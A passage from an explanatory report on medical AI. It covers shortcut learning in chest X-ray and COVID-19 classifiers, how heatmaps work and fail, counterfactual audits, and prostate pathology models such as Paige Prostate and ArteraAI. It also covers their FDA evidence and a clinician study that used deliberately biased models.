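Cues to an image's source were spread across the image. A separate network trained to identify the source was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Zech and colleagues applied its final weights to each of the 49 cells separately and found that, on average, about 36 cells were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right was especially influential, but cropping it out would have left many other cues.

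A model trained for only one hospital can also rely on the wrong features. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use differences between the scanners to help predict it.

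Testing a model at another hospital would not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. As with asthma, the data reflect treatment as well as disease. A network that detects drains would score well wherever doctors use them, but would miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need the diagnosis.

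### COVID-19 models that used markings and posture

During 2020, many teams published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Several teams took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another, so a network could get every answer right by recognizing the source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt such models to see what they had learned. The positive images were 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, and the negatives came from the same NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays that Zech and colleagues used.

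The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether something other than reliance on the wrong features could explain the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which rules out the explanation that the Spanish cases were merely too mild to show on an X-ray.

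The team then made heatmaps, some of which highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. To test whether these areas affected the prediction, the team edited the images. In one pair, a COVID-19 image and a negative one, they swapped the left-right markers. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only about 4 raised the negative image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

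DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared when the networks were tested in Spain, and part of what remained could come from shortcuts that also work there, such as posture or the patient's sex. The possibility of such shared shortcuts weakens the case for relying on external tests alone.

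These models probably harmed few patients. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave judged clinical use of such models to be "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### How heatmaps work and how they fail

The simplest heatmap uses gradients. Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for a disease, given the image $x$. The gradient

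$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

is the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter. A single pass backwards through the network, much like the one used in training, gives this number for every pixel, and the software turns the numbers into colours.

Gradients can miss the obvious. Suppose that the score rises with the brightness of a white patch until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays level. If the patch has a brightness of 2, making it slightly brighter changes nothing, so its gradient is 0 and the map leaves it blank. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by moving in small steps from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, for instance a black one, to the real image, and averaging the gradient along the way:

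$$E_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the amount the patch adds to the score. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages over many baselines taken from COVID-negative training images.

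Grad-CAM, another common method, takes gradients with respect to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In DenseNet-121, each of those maps has only 49 cells, so the result is a blurry patch that can cover a large part of a lung.

A heatmap can look convincing even if it depends little on the network it is meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network ought to change. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

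Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps barely changed in either case when the researchers randomized the model's weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. Randomization soon scrambled the positive and negative values, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

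These experiments used everyday photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes. The verdicts also depend partly on how researchers set up the check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation passes a later version. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. DeGrave and colleagues' method belongs to the same family as integrated gradients, so their heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence, but the edited images make their case strong.

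Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' markings of disease on chest X-rays. The heatmaps did worse than the humans (Harvard Medical School, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*). Grad-CAM performed best of the seven, but all differed significantly from the human benchmark (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*).

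However, a map may match the radiologists poorly either because it misrepresents the network or because it correctly shows that the network used something other than the disease. A heatmap that highlights a corner marker would score very poorly in such a comparison, even though it would be especially useful for showing that the network relied on the marker.

Tests that don't use human markings also have problems. One such test shows the network only the parts of the image that the saliency map ranks highest and measures how far the network's prediction recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this test for chest X-rays, below the 0.683 for randomly selected pixels. The paper advises caution about the measure because its results disagreed with those of a related measure and with how focused the maps looked.

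### False hope for one patient, useful evidence for an audit

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to provide the benefits people expect, such as justified trust and transparency, when a doctor is making a decision about an individual patient. They would prefer that developers test models thoroughly, both inside and outside the hospital where they were developed, and they oppose requiring explanations for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* the same year, similarly warns against requiring post hoc explanations.

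Consider a radiologist who sees a heatmap over the lower left lung and a pneumonia probability of 80%. As Cinà and colleagues pointed out, the radiologist cannot tell from the colour what the network detected there, which might be hazy tissue, the outline of the heart, or a contrast setting typical of one scanner. If the radiologist already suspects pneumonia there, the map will seem to confirm it, whichever it was. A map that highlights a corner is more informative, but it still does not show that this patient's prediction is wrong, because a patient with a suspicious marker can also have pneumonia. (Experiments on whether heatmaps make clinicians more accurate come later in this report.)

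There is also little evidence from users to counter the objection. In *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 studies that tried to make imaging models transparent and found only 3 that had evaluated the result with its intended users.

Explanations can help developers audit a model before any patient depends on it. DeGrave and colleagues had thousands of images, and they could make a guess from the heatmaps and then test it by editing an X-ray. A radiologist with one patient can do none of this. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems "only become clear once you look at many images".

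This reply concedes most of what Ghassemi and colleagues say about single patients. The two groups still disagree about rules, because DeGrave and colleagues regard explainable AI as a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports requiring an audit, but it gives little support for requiring a heatmap beside every prediction. Heatmaps are also only one tool for an audit. Zech and colleagues got their strongest evidence without heatmaps, by changing how common pneumonia was in the data from each hospital.

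Heatmaps are also poor at revealing shortcuts that have no location. Sharpness, for example, affects the whole picture, so a heatmap would have no particular place to colour. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate COVID-19 images from the rest. Each of these two properties was enough in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was enough in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

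This suggests fixing the data first, a fairly easy remedy that involves clinicians well before a model is used in patient care. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help identify likely confounders.

### Auditing with generated images

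Swapping a marker by hand is a useful test once someone suspects that marker. Generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would look if one thing about it were different, can also reveal features that nobody had suspected. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network to turn COVID-negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the generated images from real ones, and training against these improved the first two. A penalty for images that didn't match the original after being converted and then converted back discouraged unrelated changes.

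The converted images had cloudier lungs, as they should, but often also had different markers and borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, and so which features a classifier could use. To see which features the classifiers did use, the team gave them the converted images, and the classifiers reliably switched their answers.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a more targeted tool. A user types the name of a disease, and the program adds it to a real X-ray. It is designed to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, though they saw no real images for comparison. For the six conditions the team kept for its audit, the requested disease was present in 89 to 99% of the images.

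The audit started with normal X-rays, added one disease to each, and recorded how the model's predictions for other diseases changed. If adding fluid in the lungs raises the predicted chance of a hernia, the model is probably using general signs of illness as a shortcut. All four models tested showed this kind of effect. Two of them, ElixrB and Ark+, were foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many tasks. In ElixrB, adding an unrelated disease could raise an image's ranking for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

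The image editing may explain part of this. For most other conditions, 35 to 50% of the images edited to show the condition also gained an unintended enlarged heart, and a model that detected it was correct. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may contain changes no human can see.

They then trained a model on real and edited images together. Its AUC improved by 3 to 19% on the collections used to build the model or the editor, and by 1 to 11% on outside data for five of six conditions. The training also introduced a new, smaller error, in which the model tended to underestimate a second disease when a patient had two, because each edited image had only one added disease.

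### Whether newer models still use shortcuts

Cooke and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that large imaging models still take shortcuts, because they changed the image and measured the prediction. Studies that only look inside a model are harder to interpret. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines transformers, a newer design than the networks above. In a transformer, components called attention heads determine how much each part of an image contributes to the next step. One head concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Training all of the model's layers on X-rays barely changed this.

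When they switched off this head in a model trained for diagnosis, 4.9% of predictions changed for images where the head had focused on the corner, and 5.2% changed for the others. Switching off three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network carry the same information and that ordinary testing cannot detect the danger. That may be right, but the figures fit equally well with a model that detects the text without using it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise points out that being able to read the hospital or scanner from a model's internal values does not prove that its predictions depend on that information.

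Other researchers are trying to name the internal features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies the chest drain problem using 224,316 X-rays and a recent imaging model. A second network converts the model's internal values into 12,288 features, only 64 of which are active at a time, in the hope that each will represent something recognizable. The researchers keep the 120 features that best separate collapsed lungs from the rest and have a language model rate how spurious each one is. In one version, the language model looks for tubes and drains. In the other, it looks for any cue that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, so nobody has to think of drains in advance. The researchers can then use the features rated most spurious to train the imaging model to rely less, or more, on what those features mark.

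Deciding which features are spurious still takes medical judgement. Staff often use a portable scanner because a patient is too ill to travel to the radiology department, so signs of the scanner in an image help indicate how sick the patient is. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore such scanner differences may remove a shortcut, suppress medically relevant information, or both.

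## Prostate cancer models that read tissue slides

A doctor who knows where on an X-ray a model found something often still can't tell what it found. This is less of a problem with tissue slides, because prostate cancer changes the shape of glands and cells, and a pathologist who looks at the right spot under high magnification can usually see whether cancer is there. But developers have also trained models on the same slides to predict things no pathologist can see, such as whether a cancer will spread years later or whether a drug will help.

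To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor uses a needle to take thin cores of tissue, often 12 to 14. A laboratory slices the cores, stains them purple and pink, and mounts them on glass. A scanner can turn each slide into a digital whole-slide image.

### From a slide to a probability

At a common scanning resolution, each pixel covers half a thousandth of a millimetre, so a 20 by 15 millimetre area of a slide becomes an image of 40,000 by 30,000 pixels, or 1.2 billion in total. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking the slide image that much would make each pixel cover dozens of cells, and small cancers would disappear. Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019) report in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* that prostate cancer often takes up less than 1% of the tissue on a slide.

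Programs therefore cut the slide into tiles. The example slide gives about 24,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, or fewer once the program discards blank glass. An encoder, which is an image network without its final step, turns each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding. The program then has to combine thousands of embeddings into one prediction.

A pathology report gives a diagnosis for the whole slide but doesn't identify which tiles contain cancer, and outlining every tumour by hand takes experts a very long time. A multiple-instance learning model can be trained with only the slide's label. The method assumes that a slide with cancer has at least one cancerous tile and that a slide without cancer has none.

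In each round of training, Campanella and colleagues' program scored every tile and picked the highest-scoring one on each slide. It then adjusted the network so that this tile would score closer to 1 if the slide had cancer and closer to 0 if it didn't. On healthy slides, this corrected whatever the network had most mistaken for cancer. What remained were patterns that occur only on cancerous slides. (A pen mark that pathologists made only on cancerous slides would remain too.)

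Relying on the top tile is fragile, because one bad tile can change the result for the whole slide. Campanella and colleagues added a second network that reads the most suspicious tiles in sequence. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average of all the tiles:

$$z = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = w^\top \tanh(V h_k)$$

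Here $h_k$ is the embedding of tile $k$. A small network with learned weights $w$ and $V$ gives the tile a score $s_k$, and the middle formula converts the scores into attention weights $a_k$ that add up to 1. The final formula then converts the average $z$ into the probability of cancer.

For example, suppose that a slide has four tiles and that each embedding is a single number, which is high for small, crowded glands:

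| Tile | Embedding $h$ | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Weight $a$ | $a \times h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Total | | | 24.8 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

If the final formula is $p = 1/(1+e^{-(8z-4)})$, the probability of cancer is 90%. A plain average of the four embeddings would be 0.35, which gives a probability of only 23%. With 24,000 tiles instead of four, a plain average would hide a small tumour completely.

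Software can colour the tiles by their attention weights to map how much each one counted towards the prediction. Ilse and colleagues hoped that the heaviest tiles would be the cancerous ones, but they called the weights only a proxy for a score on each tile. A weight doesn't show whether a tile raised or lowered the predicted probability of cancer, so a healthy tile that lowered it could look as bright on the map as a cancerous one. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images*, describe their method as interpretable. They use the word more loosely than Rudin does, because a person can read the model's attention weights but not its embeddings.

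Campanella and colleagues trained their encoder on the diagnostic task itself and found that good performance generally took at least 10,000 slides with known diagnoses. Pathology foundation models have reduced this need. Developers train a large encoder once, on tiles from a huge number of slides without diagnoses. Virchow, a foundation model from 2024, learned from about 1.5 million slides. Other teams can then reuse the encoder, and they need labelled slides only to train the attention network and the final formula. In one method of training an encoder without diagnoses, the program makes two altered copies of a tile, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and the encoder learns to give the two copies similar embeddings and other tiles different ones.

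Holzinger wanted doctors to take part in training because rare diseases have few labelled cases. Foundation models address this shortage by training on unlabelled slides, and no doctor chooses or names what the encoder learns.

### Cancer that a pathologist can check

Campanella and colleagues trained and tested their models on 44,732 slides of prostate, skin and lymph node tissue from 15,187 patients, including slides with air bubbles, folds and blur. The prostate cancer model had an AUC of 0.991 on 1,784 slides from their own hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The AUC was about 0.03 lower when they scanned many of the same slides on another manufacturer's machine. It was about 0.06 lower on 12,727 slides that other institutions had sent for a second opinion, mostly because specificity fell. Those cases were often difficult, so differences in slide preparation may explain only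 part of the drop.

The team also tested whether detailed expert labels justify the effort. They trained a model to find breast cancer in lymph nodes on 270 public slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumours. It had an AUC of 0.930 on test slides from the same collection but only 0.727 on ordinary slides from the hospital. The model trained on thousands of hospital slides labelled only with a diagnosis had an AUC of 0.965 on hospital slides and 0.899 on the public collection, so in this comparison a large, messy sample helped more than expert annotation.

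Specialist pathologists then reviewed the slides where the models disagreed with the recorded diagnosis. The prostate model had apparently missed 12 cancers. Three of those slides had no cancer on them, three had abnormal glands that were not enough for a diagnosis, and six were real misses with very little tumour. Most of the 72 false alarms were on tissue that the pathologists agreed was suspicious. For the lymph nodes, similar corrections raised the AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. The pathologists could tell whether the model or the record was wrong because the evidence was visible on the slide.

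Campanella and colleagues calculated that pathologists could skip more than 75% of the prostate slides without missing a patient with cancer. The figure comes from one test set whose diagnoses were already known, but a hospital would have to choose its cutoff for skipping slides before knowing the diagnoses.

Paige Prostate, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in September 2021, has a more cautious design. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the pathologist reads the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis before turning on the program's result. If the program classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks the single point where cancer is most likely. If the pathologist had found no cancer, the program prompts a second look, starting at that point. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

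In the study behind the authorization, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, first alone and immediately afterwards with the program. Of these slides, 171 had cancer, and about half of those had a tumour no larger than half a millimetre. The pathologists could also defer a slide for more tests, which counted as detecting cancer. Sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity went from 88.4% to 89.5%, which could be chance. On average, each pathologist classified the 171 cancer slides like this:

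| | Cancer | Deferred | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 129 | 24 | 18 |
| With the program | 137 | 29 | 5 |

When pathologists revised their answer on a cancer they had missed, they usually moved to "deferred" rather than "cancer". This suggests they treated the mark as a reason to investigate. They weren't often misled. On the 356 benign slides, the average pathologist changed about 6 from "no cancer" to cancer or deferral, and about 10 in the other direction.

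The program was also tested alone, and the FDA summary attributes its false alarms in that test to blur, pen marks and other artifacts. Zech's and DeGrave's X-ray models had similar weaknesses, but a pathologist can dismiss a flagged pen mark in a second.

Every assisted reading in the study came straight after an unassisted one, so part of the gain may come from looking twice. The gain also varied greatly between pathologists. One generalist went from finding 73% of cancers to 97%, while the two specialists improved by only 2.9 points on average. The program alone had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%, but it was tested on different slides and with a stricter definition of success, so these figures can't show whether a pathologist using the program does better than the program alone.

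The effect on patients is probably much smaller than 7.3 points. Many men with prostate cancer have it in several cores, so a miss in one may not change the diagnosis. In practice, a pathologist who is unsure can also order special stains, which the study did not allow. The FDA said in its press statement that the study had not evaluated the effect on patients' final diagnoses. To measure that, researchers would have to follow patients through ordinary care.

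### Grades in pathologists' own terms

Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason system. They assign patterns from 3 to 5 according to how far the glands have lost their normal structure, then add two of these numbers to get a score from 6 to 10. Experts often disagree about which pattern to assign.

Programs can also assign the wrong pattern. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, a review from December 2025, shows a tumour with comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue in the middle of the cancerous glands and indicates pattern 5. Two commercial programs missed it and assigned pattern 4. A pathologist who looks at the tissue can see the mistake, but an output of only "pattern 4" doesn't show where the program went wrong.

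*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs the reasons for a grade along with the grade. Fifty-four pathologists annotated 1,015 images of small tissue cores with the features that justify a grade, such as fused glands. The network learned to label each part of an image with these features, each of which belongs to a Gleason pattern. If such a model missed comedonecrosis, that feature would be absent from the list of features it had found, so the pathologist would know what to look for.

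This differs from a post hoc explanation because the named features are a step in producing the grade. Nobody can see how the network recognizes a fused gland, but a pathologist can check by eye whether the gland is fused. The explanations didn't make the model less accurate. Mittmann and colleagues measured how well its Gleason patterns overlapped with the pathologists' on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on the features scored 0.713, and one trained directly on the patterns scored 0.691. This gives some support to Rudin's claim that readable models need not be worse, and it comes from images, where that claim is weakest.

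However, this kind of model can use only features that pathologists have already named. It inherits their disagreements and can't detect features they have overlooked.

### Predictions that no pathologist can confirm

Men with prostate cancer that hasn't spread often have radiotherapy, and many also take hormone therapy, which suppresses male hormones. On average, adding hormone therapy makes distant metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body, less likely. It also causes hot flushes, loss of libido, and loss of muscle and bone strength, and it may harm the heart. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases, so many men take the drugs without benefiting from them.

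To choose well, a doctor needs to know how much the drugs would help a patient with features $x$:

$$\text{benefit}(x) = P(\text{spread} \mid x, \text{radiotherapy}) - P(\text{spread} \mid x, \text{radiotherapy and hormones})$$

Ordinary hospital records are a poor source for this because of confounding by treatment, as in the pneumonia case: doctors give hormones to the men they are most worried about. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the drugs at random. Cancer researchers had kept biopsy slides from old trials, and *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used such archives to predict how patients would fare. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to predicting the benefit of hormones. The ArteraAI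 test bases its hormone-therapy prediction on this second model. Employees of Artera, which sells the test, took part in the research.

Spratt and colleagues trained an encoder on more than 2.5 million tiles from four trials, without giving it diagnoses or outcomes. They then trained another model on 2,024 men from two of these trials, using the encoder's embeddings, clinical data and the treatment each man had received. This second model outputs a score for how much a man would benefit, and the team classified roughly the top third as positive.

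In this second step, the men without hormones all came from one trial and the men with hormones from the other. The training comparison was therefore not randomized, and the model could have confused differences between the trials with effects of the drugs. What makes the result credible is the validation. The team fixed the model and applied it to a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormones. These were the estimated shares of men with distant metastases after 15 years:

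| Model's prediction | Men | Radiotherapy alone | With hormones | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 3.9 |

On these figures, doctors would have to treat about 10 positive men to prevent one case of metastasis, but about 200 negative men. The effect of hormone therapy differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.01). However, the model did not clearly identify men who would live longer with hormone therapy, because the difference between the groups in overall survival benefit could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). For negative men, the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to 3.7 percentage points.

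A pathologist has no way to confirm a positive result. Men with positive and negative results had similar tumour stages and levels of PSA, the blood marker for prostate cancer, and differed only slightly in Gleason score. Pathologists have no name for whatever the model detects in the tissue. Checking the result against a man's outcome takes years, and even then nobody can observe how he would have done on the other treatment.

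*Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, a review from July 2026, reports that models can predict certain molecular changes from stained tissue. A pathologist can't see those changes either, but a laboratory can test for them the same week, so these predictions are easier to check.

### What regulators authorized

Urology Times' *FDA grants de novo authorization to ArteraAI Prostate* (2025) reported the American decision in August of that year. The authorization is narrower than the validation above might suggest. According to the FDA's decision summary, the device estimates a man's risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer within ten years. It is not authorized to estimate the benefit of hormone therapy, and the authorized version uses only the slides, without the clinical facts that Spratt and colleagues included.

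The evidence came from 886 patients at three American sites, as the full tables reproduced by Innolitics show:

| Risk category | Patients | Metastasis within 10 years | Death from prostate cancer within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 28.1% | 10.2% |
| Intermediate | 214 | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Low | 528 | 3.3% | 0.6% |

The categories separate the patients well, but only 13 men died of prostate cancer, so the figures for deaths are imprecise. The study included only 72 Black patients. Among those in the low-risk category, the estimated risk of metastasis was 9.0% (confidence interval 1.3% to 26.3%), against 2.9% for other low-risk patients. The low-risk category may be less reassuring for Black men, but the study was too small to tell.

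A pathologist selects the slide or slides with the highest Gleason score, makes sure that the image is sharp, confirms that it contains cancer, and approves the report. The pathologist can check the input this way but has no means of judging whether a result of "high risk" is correct.

In Europe, by contrast, Artera has a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union, for a test that also predicts the benefit of hormone therapy. The company sells a test with a similar name in the United States that makes the same prediction, but Artera says the main American treatment guidelines include it as a prognostic test, meaning one that estimates risk. In May 2026, Artera (2026) announced FDA clearance for a breast cancer version.

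### What doctors and patients did with the result

*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from ASTuTE, an Australian trial of the ArteraAI test in men with intermediate-risk prostate cancer. Doctor and patient first decided together whether to add hormone therapy to radiotherapy, then read the test report and decided again. Of the first 200 men, 74 initially chose hormone therapy, and 52 of these decided against it after seeing the report. Only 3 of the other 126 switched to hormone therapy. The share choosing it fell from 37% to 12.5%.

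This counts against the forecast that clinicians will not use predictions nobody can explain. But these doctors had joined a trial of the test, so they may have been unusually willing to use it. Also, 85% of the results pointed towards dropping an unpleasant treatment that many patients hadn't wanted. The trial had no comparison group, and the clinics ran it in partnership with Artera.

The doctors and patients also didn't always follow the hormone prediction. Of the 30 men whom the test classified as likely to benefit from hormones, 17 did not take them. The report also gave each man's ten-year risk of metastasis. Of the 13 men in this group with a risk below 3%, 12 declined the drugs, while 12 of the 17 with a higher risk took them.

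A doctor and patient can sensibly combine the two results when considering hormone therapy. In RTOG 9408, hormone therapy cut the rate of metastasis by about two-thirds in men who tested positive. If the same reduction applied to a man with a 2% risk, his risk would fall to about 0.7%, a reduction that may not be worth months of side effects. For a man with a 10% risk, it would fall to about 3.5%. The doctor and patient can reason this way without knowing anything about the patterns in the tissue, as long as the risk and the reduction are accurate.

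### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that unexplained predictions are no stranger than much of ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because their theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" and concluded that where medicine knows little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation.

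London also interprets the asthma case differently from Caruana and colleagues. London holds that the model was right about deaths under the usual care, and that the error would be using it to decide whom to send home. The remedy is to test a model on the exact decision it will inform and use it only for that decision. By this rule, the data from 886 patients behind the FDA authorization support using ArteraAI to estimate risk, but only the RTOG 9408 result supports using it to choose hormone therapy.

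Finding and grading cancer hardly requires the choice between accuracy and explanation that worries London. Paige Prostate can mark a suspicious point without becoming less accurate, and Mittmann and colleagues' model lost no accuracy by including explanations with its grades. London's argument applies much better to ArteraAI, because a model restricted to features that pathologists can name might miss whatever predicts who benefits from hormone therapy. Nobody can be sure without training such a restricted model on data from the same men, which is the comparison Rudin would ask for.

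*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* objects that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that developers therefore have a reason to build the interpretable one, since an accurate system doesn't help patients if nobody uses it. But the ASTuTE doctors readily used an opaque test, so the objection is weak here, though it may be stronger where a prediction contradicts what a doctor can see.

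A more serious weakness in the comparison with drugs is that slides differ between hospitals, while aspirin tablets do not. Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently, and Campanella and colleagues' model did worse when only the scanner changed. A model's test results may therefore apply less well to a new hospital than a drug trial's results would. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a review from June 2026, raises this concern about models validated on trial archives, which may not represent the variety of slides in ordinary practice. The FDA summary is only partly reassuring. When three laboratories repeatedly scanned the same 52 samples, ArteraAI's raw scores varied by at most about 6%, but all three used existing slides and the same type of scanner.

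London's answer would be to keep checking models after hospitals start using them. That works well for Paige Prostate, because pathologists would soon notice if the program began marking stains and folds. If a new stain shifted ArteraAI's scores, a man might get a low-risk report by mistake, and the pathologist who approved it would see nothing wrong. The hospital would have to wait years to compare predictions with outcomes, and by then it might have changed its stain again. The lack of an explanation matters more for ArteraAI than for aspirin, but an attention map would not help much, because it would show only which tiles influenced the score. Rescanning a fixed set of slides after every change in the laboratory would be more useful.

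London also set a demanding standard for evidence, which is prospective trials that compare a system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. The research described here on ArteraAI's hormone prediction does not meet that standard. RTOG 9408 was randomized, but Spratt and colleagues applied the model to it long after treatment ended. ASTuTE is prospective and will follow 800 men, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the test improves their outcomes.

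## Whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's errors

A pathologist who approves an ArteraAI report cannot tell when its score is wrong, but a doctor who has a patient's X-ray, history and blood tests can sometimes spot a model's error. Supporters of explanations expect them to help doctors notice errors more often. To test this, an experiment has to show clinicians both right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations.

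### Clinicians who saw deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such an experiment with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

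The clinicians judged two cases without a model's predictions, as a baseline, and six more with them. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers trained the model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density indicates a patient's age. The model used a shortcut, as the COVID-19 models did, but here the researchers knew that the heatmaps showed it.

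Clinicians working alone had an accuracy of 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8%). With the models, it changed as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
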